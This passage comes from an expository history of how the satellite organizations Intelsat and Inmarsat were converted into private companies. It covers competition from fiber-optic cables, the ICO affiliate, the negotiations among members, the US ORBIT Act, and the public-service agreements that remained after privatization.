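| Television across oceans | PanAmSat and a few others | Few | Dominant, but losing share |

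Intelsat's main competition in telephone service came from fiber-optic cables. The Justice Department found that Intelsat did not dominate US routes with good cables but had market power on routes without them. GAO warned that prices might not fall even if Intelsat lost market share, because many Signatories also owned the cables. Comsat said GAO had no evidence that shared ownership weakened competition. GAO cited general studies of ownership ties between competitors, which did not really answer the point about satellites.

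The best support for GAO's concern came from television broadcasters. They said they could choose among several satellites for regional service, and chose mostly by which one reached the right viewers. But they also said prices were far higher in Europe, where governments and dominant telephone companies owned many of the satellites, than in most other places.

Intelsat had about 1,300 standard *transponders* (the units that relay signals) for broadcasts across oceans, and PanAmSat had almost 200. Much of the rivals' capacity was committed under long contracts, so a news crew that needed a link at short notice was more likely to use Intelsat. Intelsat's spare capacity looked wasteful elsewhere but was useful for these bookings. The 1984 rule that required rivals to sell capacity or lease it long-term may have helped Intelsat keep this business.

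A Brattle Group study that Comsat presented to Congress found that Intelsat's share of transoceanic video to and from the United States fell from 80 percent in 1993 to just under 50 percent in 1996. GAO thought the study probably understated Intelsat's strength because it counted only capacity in use, but accepted that Intelsat's dominance might have declined.

### How much did success depend on protection?

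Intelsat would probably have had a large business without the economic-harm test. By 1997 the Assembly had stopped applying the test and the FCC had lifted its limits on rivals' telephone traffic. Intelsat still earned a margin of about 46 percent in 2000, so its high profits did not depend on those two rules alone. The market was not open, however, because Intelsat kept its tax exemption and many of its owners still controlled their home markets.

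Protection from rivals probably did more for Intelsat's market share and prices. The US government restricted rivals little in transoceanic television, and Intelsat lost more than a third of its share of that market in three years. The restrictions were tightest in telephone service, where other satellite companies took little business and the serious competition came from cables, which the treaty did not cover.

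The argument for a single global system had also weakened. Waverman estimated that a global operator needed seven or eight satellites to be efficient, and GAO noted that Intelsat's assets might therefore support three companies. In 1965, when Intelsat had one satellite, splitting the business would have made much less sense.

The national telephone monopolies probably gave Intelsat its most valuable protection. They owned it, resold its circuits and often decided whether its competitors could operate. The treaty gave them a place to agree on a common position and, in the United States, immunity from lawsuits when they did. But their power over their home markets came from national law, so changing Intelsat's status would not end it. Governments would have to open those markets.

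## Why did Inmarsat become a company first?

Inmarsat was making money when it handed its business to a private company in April 1999, more than two years before Intelsat did the same. Gleason told the Senate that Inmarsat had revenue of $369 million in 1996 and $137 million left after costs. No other operator yet offered mobile satellite service worldwide, but Inmarsat's members expected new competitors and could not agree to pay for the satellites needed to compete with them.

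Sagar, a senior attorney at Inmarsat, traces the change to 1989, when Olof Lundberg, its first Director General, told the Assembly that the organization had to be free to act more commercially. A working group of governments and Signatories began studying reforms in 1991. For two years it looked for changes that would keep the treaty organization in place, such as letting some Signatories volunteer capital for new satellites or allowing joint ventures with private firms. After that, a plan for a satellite phone dominated the agenda.

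### The handheld-phone project

Inmarsat's customers in the mid-1990s used terminals ranging in size from a briefcase to a ship's antenna about a meter across. Motorola and other companies were planning phones the size of a cellular handset, linked to satellites in much lower orbits than Inmarsat's. Motorola's Iridium system needed 66 satellites at 780 kilometers. Inmarsat planned to respond with Inmarsat-P, a system of 12 satellites at 10,350 kilometers, according to *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995). Auckenthaler, Inmarsat's general counsel, expected the system to cost nearly $3 billion.

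That was about eight times Inmarsat's yearly revenue. Each Signatory would have had to contribute in proportion to its investment share, so Comsat, with about 23 percent, would have owed almost $700 million. Comsat's total 1994 revenue was $827 million. Signatories that mainly served ships also saw little reason to pay for a service aimed at people on land.

Signatories had to pay for any project the Council approved, but they could vote against approving it. Under the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976), a substantive decision needed the support of a majority of the Council's representatives, with at least two-thirds of the votes. Larger investors had more votes, so Comsat and a few other large investors could block any project they did not want to fund.

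Inmarsat's Signatories, like Intelsat's, had unlimited liability for claims that insurance did not cover. If such claims came to $600 million, a Signatory with a 10 percent share would owe $60 million on top of what it had already invested. This liability had mattered less when Inmarsat had an assured market at sea, but a $3 billion venture with several rivals might well fail and leave large debts.

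Auckenthaler explains that Inmarsat could not sell shares to outsiders. It could still raise outside money in other ways, since Article X of the Operating Agreement allowed loans in exceptional circumstances and Inmarsat had already financed satellites through leases. GAO even counted easy access to capital among Inmarsat's advantages, so Sagar's claim that the Agreement ruled out external capital is too strong. But the Signatories would have had to supply the money to repay a loan even if the project failed. Only outside shareholders could have taken on some of that risk.

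### A separate company, ICO

Six large Signatories, including Comsat, proposed giving the project to a fully independent company. Many smaller Signatories objected, so they compromised on an affiliate, which became ICO Global Communications. In May 1994 the Council decided that Inmarsat would pay at most $150 million for no more than 15 percent of the ordinary shares. Signatories could buy as much of the rest as they liked, or none. Flight International reported that investors from more than 40 countries had filed plans to invest over $1 billion.

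The Convention did not mention affiliates, so governments insisted on an extraordinary Assembly in December 1994 to decide whether the Council could create an affiliate. The Assembly agreed by acclamation that it could. Auckenthaler defended the decision by comparing the treaty to a constitution, whose meaning can develop with circumstances. Inmarsat had 75 member states by then, up from 28 when the Convention took effect, and Auckenthaler thought the founders' intentions should not override the wishes of the current members.

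Because investment in ICO was voluntary, Comsat's exposure was much smaller. By 1997 it owned about 1.5 percent of ICO directly and another 2.4 percent through its share of Inmarsat's stake. If Inmarsat had built the system itself, Comsat would have had to fund 23 percent of it.

However, ICO was not fully separate from its parent. Inmarsat and its Signatories were to keep at least 70 percent of the company, and GAO warned that the Signatories might admit ICO to their home markets and keep its rivals out. Gleason added that Inmarsat would pay its Signatories a return on the ICO investment before ICO had earned anything. That money presumably came from charges to Inmarsat's existing customers, although US officials had made a ban on such subsidies a condition of their support.

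### Did Inmarsat miss an opportunity?

In 1998, Sagar reported a view that Inmarsat had lost a valuable business by letting the phone project go, and blamed its "outdated structures". Events the next year suggested that Inmarsat was better off without the project.

Iridium began service in November 1998 and had only 55,000 customers by the following summer, too few to cover the interest on its debt, according to a case study from New York University's Stern business school. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 13 August 1999. It owed its investors and bondholders $3 billion, according to the aerospace journalist Furniss.

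ICO filed for bankruptcy protection two weeks later, before it had served any customers. The planned cost of its network had grown to $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Telephone Firm ICO Files for Bankruptcy Protection*. Flight International reported that ICO had raised $3.1 billion and still needed $1.6 billion. Iridium's failure had scared off the investors who might have supplied the rest.

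If Inmarsat had kept the project, it could have called on its members for capital and might have finished the network when ICO could not. It would then probably have had too few customers, as Iridium did, and its Signatories would have been liable for the debts. Comsat's 23 percent share of $4.6 billion would have been more than $1 billion. Many Signatories did lose money on ICO, whose stock fell by more than half in the months before it filed for bankruptcy. But apart from Inmarsat's own limited stake, the losses fell on members that had chosen to invest.

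There was some demand for satellite phones. A startup bought Iridium's operating assets for $25 million in 2000 and kept the network running. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium* recounts that in 2003 Alaskan rescuers called Iridium to help find a missing pilot who had carried one of its phones. The telecommunications investor Craig McCaw led a $1.2 billion rescue of ICO, which emerged from bankruptcy in May 2000. The business could evidently support an owner who had bought the satellites for far less than they cost to build, but Inmarsat's members would have paid full price.

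Sagar's complaint about the structure is more convincing when applied to Inmarsat's other plans. In early 1996 the Council dropped a proposed global navigation service because many Signatories would not invest more under the existing rules. Then two of the larger Signatories said they would not pay for a fourth generation of ordinary Inmarsat satellites. Gleason credits this refusal with reviving the talks on restructuring, which had slowed after the creation of ICO.

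The refusal threatened Inmarsat's main business, though not immediately. Inmarsat had only begun launching its third generation of satellites in 1996 and expected each to last at least 13 years, so many members saw no need to hurry.

### Four possible structures

Between 1995 and 1998 the members considered four structures.

| Structure | What would change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization with a subsidiary or affiliate | A separate company would provide new services | Little support, because the organization would keep its old problems and might create another ICO |
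| Reformed treaty organization | New rules on voting and finance | Some key members wanted more |
| Public corporation created by treaty | A company-style board and shares, without national registration | Doubts about limited liability and the chances of a stock market listing |
| Company under national law | The company would take over the business, and a small treaty body would oversee its public duties | Adopted |

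The treaty corporation seemed a natural compromise because it could have given investors most of what they wanted from a company while keeping the business under governments. In 1995 Auckenthaler thought full privatization was unlikely and that a treaty could give shareholders limited liability without the corporation having to register in any country.

Later legal advice cast doubt on this. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and in some of them it has no force in domestic courts until the legislature passes a law. If Inmarsat became a treaty corporation and failed, a creditor could sue one of its shareholders in a country outside the treaty, and the court there might not accept that the treaty limited what the shareholder owed. Even a law in the corporation's home country might not settle the matter abroad, because courts are much more used to foreign companies with limited liability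 than to corporations that exist only by treaty.

According to Sagar, the Signatories would not take that risk. That ruled out the structure that might have best suited governments that wanted Inmarsat to be more businesslike but not private.

A national company still had to satisfy the Assembly. In early 1996 it had rejected an American request to study complete privatization and insisted that any new structure preserve Inmarsat's "intergovernmental character". The plan eventually met that demand by leaving a treaty body in place after the conversion, with powers over safety services. Inmarsat's best-known public duty, carrying distress communications, was specific enough to write into a contract. Gleason found Intelsat's duties less precise, which may be one reason Inmarsat was easier to convert.

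### The 1997 deadlock

Sagar divides the members into two broad groups. Developed countries with large investments, which had privatized their own telephone companies, wanted fundamental change. A mixed group with smaller investments, including many developing countries, accepted some reform but wanted the treaty organization to keep running the satellites. Some feared that a private company would decide their markets were not worth serving. Privatization would also replace their equal vote in the Assembly with a tiny shareholding.

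Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Inmarsat Privatization* (1999), an American law firm's bulletin, describes much the same split. But the vote that produced the deadlock was about something narrower. In May 1997, three months after Britain formally proposed the treaty amendments for a national company, the Council voted on three options. All of them led to a company that would sell shares to the public, and they differed mainly in when it would do so and who would decide:

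- A company owned mainly by the Signatories, whose board would approve any public sale, got slightly more than 50 percent of the votes.
- A similar company, whose shareholders would approve the sale, also fell short of the required two-thirds.
- An immediate public sale, the American preference, got slightly more than 33 percent.

If no member voted for both the first and last options, more than 83 percent of the weighted votes went to some form of company. The large investors mostly agreed that Inmarsat should stop being a treaty organization, but disagreed about how soon outsiders should own it.

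Signatories could gain a lot from a public sale because listed shares could be worth much more than the book value they received under the treaty rules. The US government also wanted outside owners because the existing owners controlled access to many national markets. But some smaller Signatories wanted to delay a public sale, since new shares would dilute their holdings further.

Large investors could block a plan in the Council, where smaller members had little weight. But a treaty amendment needed two-thirds of the governments present and voting in the Assembly, so smaller states could block it there. A successful plan therefore had to offer something to both groups.

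The talks stalled for about six months. By the end of September, negotiators were beginning to see "a light at the end of the tunnel", as Gleason told a House committee (*Testimony of Jack Gleason on Communications Satellite Competition and Privatization Act*, 1997). In March 1998 the Council recommended the national company, which would work toward a public share offering within about two years. That target was not binding, but the European Commission, which had cleared the plan under competition law, could reconsider if no offering took place within three years.

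### What the earth station operators wanted

The plan also needed the support of Signatories that owned land earth stations and resold Inmarsat's capacity. Many of them sat on the Council, which set the wholesale price, so they helped decide what they paid Inmarsat.

Inmarsat's way of measuring use worsened the conflict of interest. A call did not count as a Signatory's use merely because its earth station handled it, so a Signatory could buy far more capacity than its investment share suggested. For example, a Signatory might hold 4 percent of the capital while its station carried 10 percent of the traffic. If Inmarsat raised charges by a total of $10 million and paid all of it to investors, that Signatory would pay $1 million more and get back $400,000. Unless it could pass the increase on to customers, it would do better with low wholesale prices and a low return on its investment.

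An independent company would have the opposite incentive. It could raise wholesale prices, or open its own stations and sell directly to customers. The operators would consent only if they were protected against this, and the two sides settled the terms only in mid-1998, after the Assembly had approved the new structure.

The settlement was a standard distributor agreement between the company and each operator. For five years the company had to provide its existing services at steadily falling wholesale prices. During that time it could not run earth stations in competition with the operators or resell the services itself. New services were exempt.

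Sagar thought the agreement favored the operators and might prevent the company from making the most of its business. The cost fell on all the shareholders, including former Signatories that owned no earth stations and got nothing in return. But the company regained its freedom to negotiate fairly soon. Via Satellite's *Stratos, Inmarsat Renew Distribution Agreement* (2003) reports that the agreement with Stratos, a large distributor, would expire in 2004 and that the two firms had agreed on a replacement through 2009.

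### The terms of the conversion

The business went to two new English companies in London, a subsidiary and its parent, which the former Signatories owned. Each Signatory exchanged its investment share for ordinary shares in the parent, and no cash changed hands. A Signatory with 5 percent of Inmarsat thus received 5 percent of the parent.

| | Treaty organization | Private company |
|---|---|---|
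| Duty to invest | In proportion to use | None |
| Liability for claims | Unlimited, in proportion to investment | Limited |
| Selling a stake | At book value, through resets or withdrawal | At a negotiated price, but only to other shareholders in the first year |
| Governing body | Council of 22 representatives | Board of up to 15 directors |
| Whose interests it served | Representatives could favor their own Signatories | Directors owed a duty to the company |
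| Tax exemption and legal immunity | Yes | No |

No investor could own more than 15 percent of the company except Comsat, which could keep its existing stake of about 22 percent for the time being. An owner above the limit could cast only 15 percent of the votes, according to *Developments in International Telecommunications* (Lyall 1998), a law professor's account. Comsat therefore kept its full claim on profits but lost about a third of its voting power.

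Three board seats were for directors from smaller shareholders or developing countries. Those directors could not block a decision by themselves, but they gave small investors more say than their shares alone would have.

The United States opposed both an ownership limit and a special share with veto powers for the remaining treaty body, but lost on both points. It also wanted to stop the company from using the name "Inmarsat", because the name might give it an advantage over competitors. The Council replied that Signatories had built up the name's reputation at great cost and that it belonged with the business. In the end, the treaty body kept legal ownership of the name and licensed it to the company for free.

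### Converting before ratification

The conversion required amendments to the Convention, which normally took effect only after two-thirds of the member states, whose Signatories held two-thirds of the investment shares, had formally accepted them. The Assembly had adopted amendments on land mobile service in 1989, but they did not receive enough acceptances until February 1997. Auckenthaler had warned that if restructuring took as long, it would probably not be worth doing.

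The Assembly instead used *provisional application*, in which states act on a treaty change before ratifying it. The law of treaties allows this, but it was unusual for an international organization's assembly to impose it on members. Some members' constitutions prohibited it without special legislation, so the negotiators proposed making the decision subject to each member's own laws.

Auckenthaler had pointed out a risk in this method in 1995. If more than a third of the members later refused to ratify the amendments, they would fail even though a private company would already own the satellites. Members could reduce this risk by getting nearly everyone to agree first. In September 1998, at a meeting in Rhodes, the Assembly adopted the plan without a vote.

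The US government had worked for privatization since at least 1993, but it might not have been able to take part. The chairman of the House Commerce Committee maintained that Congress had to pass a new law first. The other members went ahead anyway. According to RCR Wireless' *MSS Briefs*, the Council had aimed for 1 January 1999. The transfer took place on 15 April. Iridium and ICO, two of the competitors that had made privatization seem urgent, were bankrupt by the end of August.

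The investors who wanted to sell their shares had to wait longer. By the autumn of 2003 the Inmarsat company had prepared for a public offering five times, spending more than $10 million, but weak stock markets had prevented each one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Inmarsat Has Complied with the ORBIT Act* (2004), a presentation by the company's lawyers to the FCC. Two investment firms, Apax Partners and Permira, then bought control, partly with borrowed money. Of 85 former Signatories, 70 sold their entire stakes. Comsat, by then part of Lockheed, kept about 14 percent.

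## Why was Intelsat privatized while it was still profitable?

Intelsat's member governments voted to privatize it in October 1999, six months after Inmarsat became a company. According to figures Gleason gave the Senate, Intelsat's revenue rose from $706 million in 1994 to $911 million in 1996, and its surplus over expenses rose from $281 million to $341 million. But Intelsat's owners expected competitors to cut into those profits, and many of them wanted shares they could sell, which are worth most while a business is doing well. The US government had also been pressing for change since about 1994.

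### Cables and rival satellites

In 1988 AT&T completed TAT-8, the first fiber-optic cable across an ocean. It added 37,800 voice paths across the North Atlantic at $3,600 each, and its successor, TAT-12/13, added 600,000 at about $1,000 each. Intelsat charged its Signatories about $3,300 a year for a telephone circuit in 1992. A telephone company that owned part of TAT-8 therefore paid little more to build a path than to rent a satellite circuit for a year, though it also had to pay to run the cable. Calls over fiber also avoided the delay and echo of satellite calls.

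Fiber-optic cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, according to a Brattle Group study cited by GAO. Brattle prepared the study for Comsat, which wanted to show that it faced strong competition. Waverman counted fewer countries in 1997, with cable links in 66 of Intelsat's 139 members. On either count, cables had reached most of the busy routes but left out a large part of the world.

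*Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005), a legal history of the privatization, cites FCC figures for 1996 showing that cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites between the United States and overseas countries, and six times as much private-line traffic. Even so, GAO found that Intelsat's telephone business was still growing, because the total number of calls was rising fast enough to make up for its falling share.

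The number of private satellites was also growing. By 1999 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and only 17 of them belonged to Intelsat. Hughes Electronics had bought PanAmSat, and together the two companies had about 20 satellites in orbit or planned.

### The plan to split Intelsat

Comsat proposed in 1994 that both Intelsat and Inmarsat become fully private companies. Few other Signatories were interested.

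The US government considered several ways to restructure Intelsat, such as privatizing it immediately or moving about two-thirds of its assets into two or three competing global companies. It settled on a milder plan because many other members were less enthusiastic about competition. Under the proposal it submitted in March 1996, a new company would take about half of Intelsat's assets, including its newer satellites, and concentrate on television to homes, news gathering and internet services. A smaller treaty organization would keep the rest and make sure every country stayed connected.

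The plan required the new company to sell 60 percent of its shares to outsiders within a year, and at least 80 percent within three years. US officials hoped that Signatories with only a small stake would have less reason to keep the new company's rivals out of their home markets.

A coalition of private satellite companies, including PanAmSat, wanted at least two new companies, with each Signatory allowed to invest in only one. Suppose France's Signatory owned part of company A and India's owned part of company B. To get A into India, France might have to let B into its own market, and would then find it harder to exclude other companies. GAO doubted that a second company would add much, because competition was already developing in the markets it had studied.

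Other members resisted the 20 percent limit on Signatories' ownership and wanted to transfer fewer satellites. By July 1997 Gleason expected the new company to get four to six of Intelsat's 24. In 1998 Intelsat set up the company in the Netherlands as New Skies Satellites and gave it six satellites, about half as many as the United States had asked for.

In a speech reported by SpaceDaily, Intelsat's Director General, Conny Kullman, described New Skies as a step toward full privatization. Full privatization was probably not the original plan. In 1996 members were still discussing how to preserve a treaty organization that ran satellites. In *Privatizing an International Cooperative?* (1996), Galloway also expected some services to go private while others stayed under a collective arrangement. Creating New Skies left most of Intelsat with the same voting rules, unlimited liability and investment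 duties as before.

### The Penang vote

By 1998 Intelsat's management was arguing that treaty status had become a handicap. Kullman told Congress that Intelsat's public duties and the practice of seeking consensus among 143 members limited how it could respond to competitors. Intelsat was also restricted to selling satellite capacity, so it could not offer customers a complete service.

Congress was considering a harsher solution. In June 1997 Representative Thomas Bliley introduced a bill that would have made Intelsat sell its satellites to companies independent of the Signatories. Intelsat opposed the bill, but the House passed it in 1998 by 403 votes to 16. The Senate did not act on it, but passed its own version in July 1999.

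That October in Penang, Malaysia, the Assembly of Parties voted unanimously to turn Intelsat into a corporation without privileges or immunities. The announcement, published in *Intelsat Votes To Privatize* (Energy Daily, 1999), gives Intelsat's continued commercial success as the most important reason. Kullman hoped to have the company running by April 2001.

Soon after the vote, the Board of Governors listed seven reasons why the treaty structure could not last:

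- Prices could not respond quickly to the market.
- Decisions were slow, and competitors could watch them being made.
- Unlimited liability made the owners too cautious.
- Intelsat could not readily raise money by selling shares to the public.
- Members' investments were tied to their use of the satellites.
- Intelsat had difficulty making money from its intellectual property.
- Governments decided who could distribute its services.

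The list is useful evidence of what the investors disliked, but they wrote it to justify a decision that the Assembly had already made.

### What developing countries wanted

Developing countries that depended on Intelsat feared that a private owner would raise prices or drop unprofitable routes. Katkin also describes a political worry that the US government might use trade sanctions to cut a country off if the company came under American law.

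More than half of Intelsat's members had no cable link in 1997. The plan needed a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, so these countries had enough votes to stop it, and the investors had to offer them something.

The Assembly decided that eligible countries would get contracts, called lifeline connectivity obligations, that guaranteed them capacity and protected them against price increases for a set number of years. A small treaty organization would supervise the contracts but own no satellites. The privatized company also had to maintain global coverage and offer access without discrimination.

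In exchange, these countries gave up an equal vote in the organization that ran the satellites. A contract protected the service they already relied on, but it gave them less influence than a vote over what the company built next. Their unanimous support suggests that they found the guarantees acceptable or did not expect to get better ones by holding out. The United States had long wanted the plan, and its support for the guarantees probably made it easier for these countries to agree.

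### How the ORBIT Act worked

The U.S. Congress' *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), known as the ORBIT Act, became law in March 2000, more than four months after the Penang vote. It used the FCC's power over licenses to influence how Intelsat privatized. After 1 April 2001, when Intelsat or its successor applied for a US license, or an American company asked to use its satellites, the FCC had to decide whether the privatization would harm competition in the United States. The main criteria were:

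- The successor had to be a company under the laws of a country that had opened its satellite market through the World Trade Organization (WTO).
- It could not keep Intelsat's immunities or its preferential access to orbital positions.
- Most of its directors had to be independent of the former Signatories.
- It had to sell shares to the public, list them on a major stock exchange and "substantially dilute" the former Signatories' ownership.
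- No intergovernmental organization could own any part of it.

If the privatization failed this test, the FCC had to restrict or refuse permission for "non-core" services, meaning everything except ordinary telephone calls and occasional television transmissions. Intelsat could therefore have lost its American business in private networks and permanent television links. This was a serious threat because about 22 percent of its worldwide traffic began or ended in the United States in 1999.

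Some restrictions applied immediately. Until it privatized, Intelsat could not start offering services in certain high-frequency bands or satellite television to homes, and the US government had to oppose its requests for orbital positions for these new services. If it complied, Intelsat would gain access to the US domestic market, from which it had long been barred.

The Act also put pressure on member governments. It required the Commerce Department to list countries outside the WTO that blocked private satellites or did not support this kind of privatization. The FCC could then forbid US telephone companies to pay telephone companies in those countries more than the cost of completing calls from the US, which would remove any profit the foreign companies made on those calls.

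The State Department had warned that legislation was unnecessary and might backfire, since Intelsat was already making progress. The European Commission raised a different objection in August 2000, questioning whether the Act was compatible with US commitments in the WTO. GAO explains that if Intelsat's successor were a foreign company, refusing it a license could have led to a trade dispute. The US threat was therefore probably stronger against the treaty organization than against a company that had privatized in the wrong way.

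### The transfer and the missing share offering

In January 2000, two months before the Act passed, a new Delaware company owned by Intelsat's Signatories applied for US licenses for 17 existing and ten planned satellites. The FCC granted the licenses conditionally in August.

All 144 member governments approved the final plan in November 2000, according to Intelsat's announcement, published by SpaceRef as *Historic Assembly Says All Systems Go for 2001*. Under the plan, a parent company in Bermuda would own the business, and the Delaware company would hold the satellites and US licenses. Most of the board's directors would be independent, and a public share offering would follow within a year of privatization.

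The transfer took place on 18 July 2001, and each Signatory received shares in proportion to its investment. The Act had set a deadline of 1 April, and Kullman had also named April after the Penang meeting. The members chose the later date because some needed approval from their legislatures. Intelsat kept its access to the US market despite the delay, and in May 2001 the FCC found that the plan met the Act's requirements, provided that the share offering followed.

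The offering never took place. The FCC and Congress kept postponing it, with the FCC citing poor market conditions.

| When Congress acted | Deadline for the offering | Latest date the FCC could allow |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | About October 2001 | December 2002 |
| October 2002 | December 2003 | June 2004 |
| May 2004 | June 2005 | December 2005 |
| October 2004 | None, if former Signatories' ownership fell substantially in another way | – |

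In December 2003 the FCC warned Intelsat that it would revoke the company's permission to serve the United States if it missed the deadline. Intelsat filed for a public offering in March 2004 but withdrew the filing in late May, after Congress gave it more time. Former Signatories still owned 76.6 percent of the shares that month, down from 86.1 percent at the transfer. An Intelsat official quoted by GAO said that a sale to private investors in January 2005 left no former Signatories among the owners.

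The Act had also imposed an 11-year ban on any merger between the Intelsat company and New Skies. Congress lifted the ban in July 2005 (Satellite Today, *With ORBIT Act Restrictions Lifted, Will Consolidation Follow?*, 2005).

### Had Intelsat lost its technical advantage?

Intelsat had lost its advantage on busy telephone routes, where fiber was cheaper and better. It was still strong in transoceanic television and in places without cables. Its revenue and profit were both rising, so losing its advantage in telephone traffic had not yet caused a financial crisis.

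Competition mattered mainly because members expected it to take business from Intelsat. They had accepted slow decisions and uniform prices when customers had few alternatives, but both would lose Intelsat money if customers could leave. Competition also weakened the original case for a treaty organization, because private investors were now willing to pay for global satellite systems.

### How much did US policy matter?

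The Assembly decided to privatize Intelsat before the ORBIT Act passed, so the Act cannot explain the decision. But delegates in Penang knew that Congress was likely to legislate. The House had passed a bill by a wide margin the year before, and the Senate had passed its own bill three months before the meeting.

US pressure alone had not been enough earlier in the decade. Other members showed little interest in Comsat's 1994 proposal and reduced the 1996 plan to a much smaller spin-off. By 1999 they had more reasons of their own to agree. Many governments were selling their telephone companies, and in February 1997, 69 governments had signed a WTO agreement to open telecommunications markets. Intelsat mentioned both the end of telephone monopolies and the trend toward privatization in a statement to a United Nations conference.

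The WTO agreement may also have made treaty status less valuable. FCC officials told GAO in 1996 that Intelsat might not benefit from such an agreement because it was not organized under any one country's laws. A company based in a WTO country would have a clearer right to enter the markets that other members had promised to open.

The ORBIT Act probably influenced the form of the new company more than the decision to create it. Intelsat's members had already decided at Penang that it would become a corporation and lose its immunities. The final plan included an independent board and a public offering, both of which the Act required, though Inmarsat's members had agreed to work toward a public offering without such a law. The Act seems to have done little to open foreign markets. Most of the companies and experts GAO interviewed credited trade agreements and the privatization of telephone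 companies with opening them, and only one satellite company credited the Act.

### Did the end of the Cold War matter?

The timing makes the end of the Cold War a weak explanation, because President Reagan had already approved competing satellite systems in 1984. Washington did have less reason to protect Intelsat after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, since it had created the organization partly to compete with the Soviets for influence.

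The Board's seven reasons and Kullman's testimony do not mention the Cold War either. Its end may have made privatization easier for Washington to accept, but there is little evidence that it caused the decision.

### What the owners stood to gain

Three of the Board's seven reasons concerned the owners' money: unlimited liability, the lack of access to stock markets, and the link between investment and use. Gleason had already reported in 1997 that large Signatories had little opportunity to turn their investments into cash, and that some wanted to break that link.

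In 2000, 63 private Signatories held about 70 percent of Intelsat's equity, and 80 government-owned ones held the rest. The private companies answered to their own shareholders, who had little reason to accept unlimited liability for a satellite business.

A hypothetical example shows why profitability could encourage privatization. If Intelsat's profit of $504 million in 2000 was a 17 percent return on about $3 billion of capital, a Signatory with a 5 percent share could expect about $150 million for its stake under the treaty's book-value rules. If stock market investors were satisfied with a 10 percent return, they would pay about $5 billion for the same profit, and the Signatory's stake would be worth about $250 million.

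Tax could wipe out the gain. At Comsat's tax rate, the same profit would shrink to about $307 million, and investors wanting a 10 percent return would pay only $3.1 billion. This may be why the Penang decision called for an "optimal tax" structure and why the parent company was incorporated in Bermuda, which did not tax corporate income.

The evidence for this explanation is strong, although the public announcements naturally emphasized the organization's success more than its owners' gains. The owners were slow to sell after 2001, but that is weak evidence against the explanation, because they had no easy way to sell without a public offering.

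### Were decisions too slow?

Kullman and the Board complained about slow decisions, as Comsat had in 1996, but did not show how much business Intelsat had lost. Lyall, whom Katkin quotes, doubted that a commercial company would necessarily be more efficient.

Intelsat's privatization moved slowly while its members disagreed, but fairly quickly once they agreed. A working party was studying new structures by January 1995, more than six years before the transfer. After members agreed in Penang to privatize, they approved a detailed plan within 13 months and completed it eight months later. A board of private shareholders might have outvoted the objectors sooner.

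Some of Kullman's complaints were also about what Intelsat was allowed to do. Even with a faster Board, Intelsat would have remained a wholesaler that could not sell directly to most customers without their governments' permission.

### What Inmarsat shows

Inmarsat's members approved its privatization before any global competitor in mobile satellite service had begun operating. Privatization therefore does not require existing competition, though it might require the expectation of competition.

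| Explanation | Intelsat | Inmarsat |
|---|---|---|
| Lost technical advantage | Yes on cable routes, but profits were still rising | No global rival when members decided |
| US policy | Strong pressure, with bills in Congress before the vote | Strong pressure, but members rejected several US terms |
| End of the Cold War | Little evidence | Little evidence, and safety at sea was the main public purpose |
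| Tradable shares and limited liability | Prominent in the Board's reasons | Central to the choice of a national company |
| Slow decisions | A common complaint, with little measurement | A common complaint, and a deadlock in 1997 |

The comparison with Inmarsat suggests that expected competition and the terms of ownership best explain Intelsat's privatization. Both were major factors at Inmarsat, where two large Signatories had refused to pay for new satellites. Intelsat's members had not refused, but they had invested under similar rules.

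The two cases are not independent, however. Comsat was the largest investor in both organizations, and many countries belonged to both. By the time Intelsat's members met in Penang, they could also copy Inmarsat's arrangement, in which a small treaty body oversaw a private company.

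## What became of the public duties after privatization?

Inmarsat and Intelsat each left behind a small treaty organization that owned no satellites. IMSO supervises the Inmarsat company, and the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) supervises the Intelsat company. Each organization signed a public services agreement with its company, in which the company accepted duties in return for the business it received. The Inmarsat company still carries distress calls from ships, and IMSO checks that it can. The Intelsat company's duties also remain in force, but in 2025 ITSO could not tell whether the company had met them.

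### Inmarsat's agreement

The Inmarsat company accepted five duties in April 1999, according to IMSO's *French Text of the Public Services Agreement* (1999):

- to keep distress and safety services available to ships at all times
- to serve customers without discriminating by nationality
- to operate only for peaceful purposes
- to try to serve every area that needed mobile satellite service, including remote parts of developing countries
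- to compete fairly

English law governed the agreement, but IMSO's means of enforcement varied by duty. For distress service and non-discrimination, the company agreed in advance that a breach would cause IMSO irreparable harm and that IMSO could seek an injunction. This helped IMSO because courts usually award money for a broken contract, and IMSO itself would lose little money if a distress call failed. IMSO could take a dispute about service to remote areas to arbitration in London, but the company had promised only to try to provide that service. Arbitration did not cover peaceful use or fair competition, which IMSO could raise only with the company's managers, directors or shareholders.

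The company also paid for its own supervision. It owed IMSO £300,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and provided a £100,000 fund that IMSO could spend on legal action against the company. The annual payment was enough for only a very small office, but IMSO did not have to negotiate for the basic sum each year.

IMSO also held a single *special share* in the parent company. *The Protection of the Public Interest in the Light of the Commercialisation* (Lyall, 2004) explains that IMSO could use it to block a voluntary winding-up, changes to the public duties in the company's founding documents, and any proposal that would seriously affect those duties. An ordinary investor would need a large stake to do this. Lyall expected the share to matter more once outside investors replaced the original owners, who mostly came from IMSO's member states. The share seems to have survived the 2003 buyout,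 since Inmarsat's *Form 20-F* lists one "special rights preference share" alongside about 100 million ordinary shares at the end of 2008.

Under the amended Inmarsat convention, Britain, as the host of the company's headquarters, also had to take whatever measures its laws allowed to keep the distress service going.

### Intelsat's agreement

The Intelsat company's agreement of July 2001, reprinted in ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (C)(II)* (2018), made the promises of global coverage, lifeline contracts and fair access legally binding. The company met the coverage duty if it offered capacity on at least one satellite over each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans, within set ranges of orbital positions.

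The lifeline contracts protected fewer countries than had worried about privatization. Lyall reports that twelve countries qualified, compared with the 73 that Waverman had counted as wholly dependent on satellites. By Lyall's account each contract lasted twelve years, so those signed at privatization would have expired around 2013.

ITSO could take the company to arbitration, but the arbitrator had to avoid "undue impairment of Intelsat's commercial flexibility". If the company was in default, the arbitrator could order it to fix the problem, but the company had reasonable discretion over how to do so. The arbitrator could keep the case open and issue further orders if the remedy didn't work. ITSO's right to information was stronger, since an arbitrator could directly order the company to hand over its reports.

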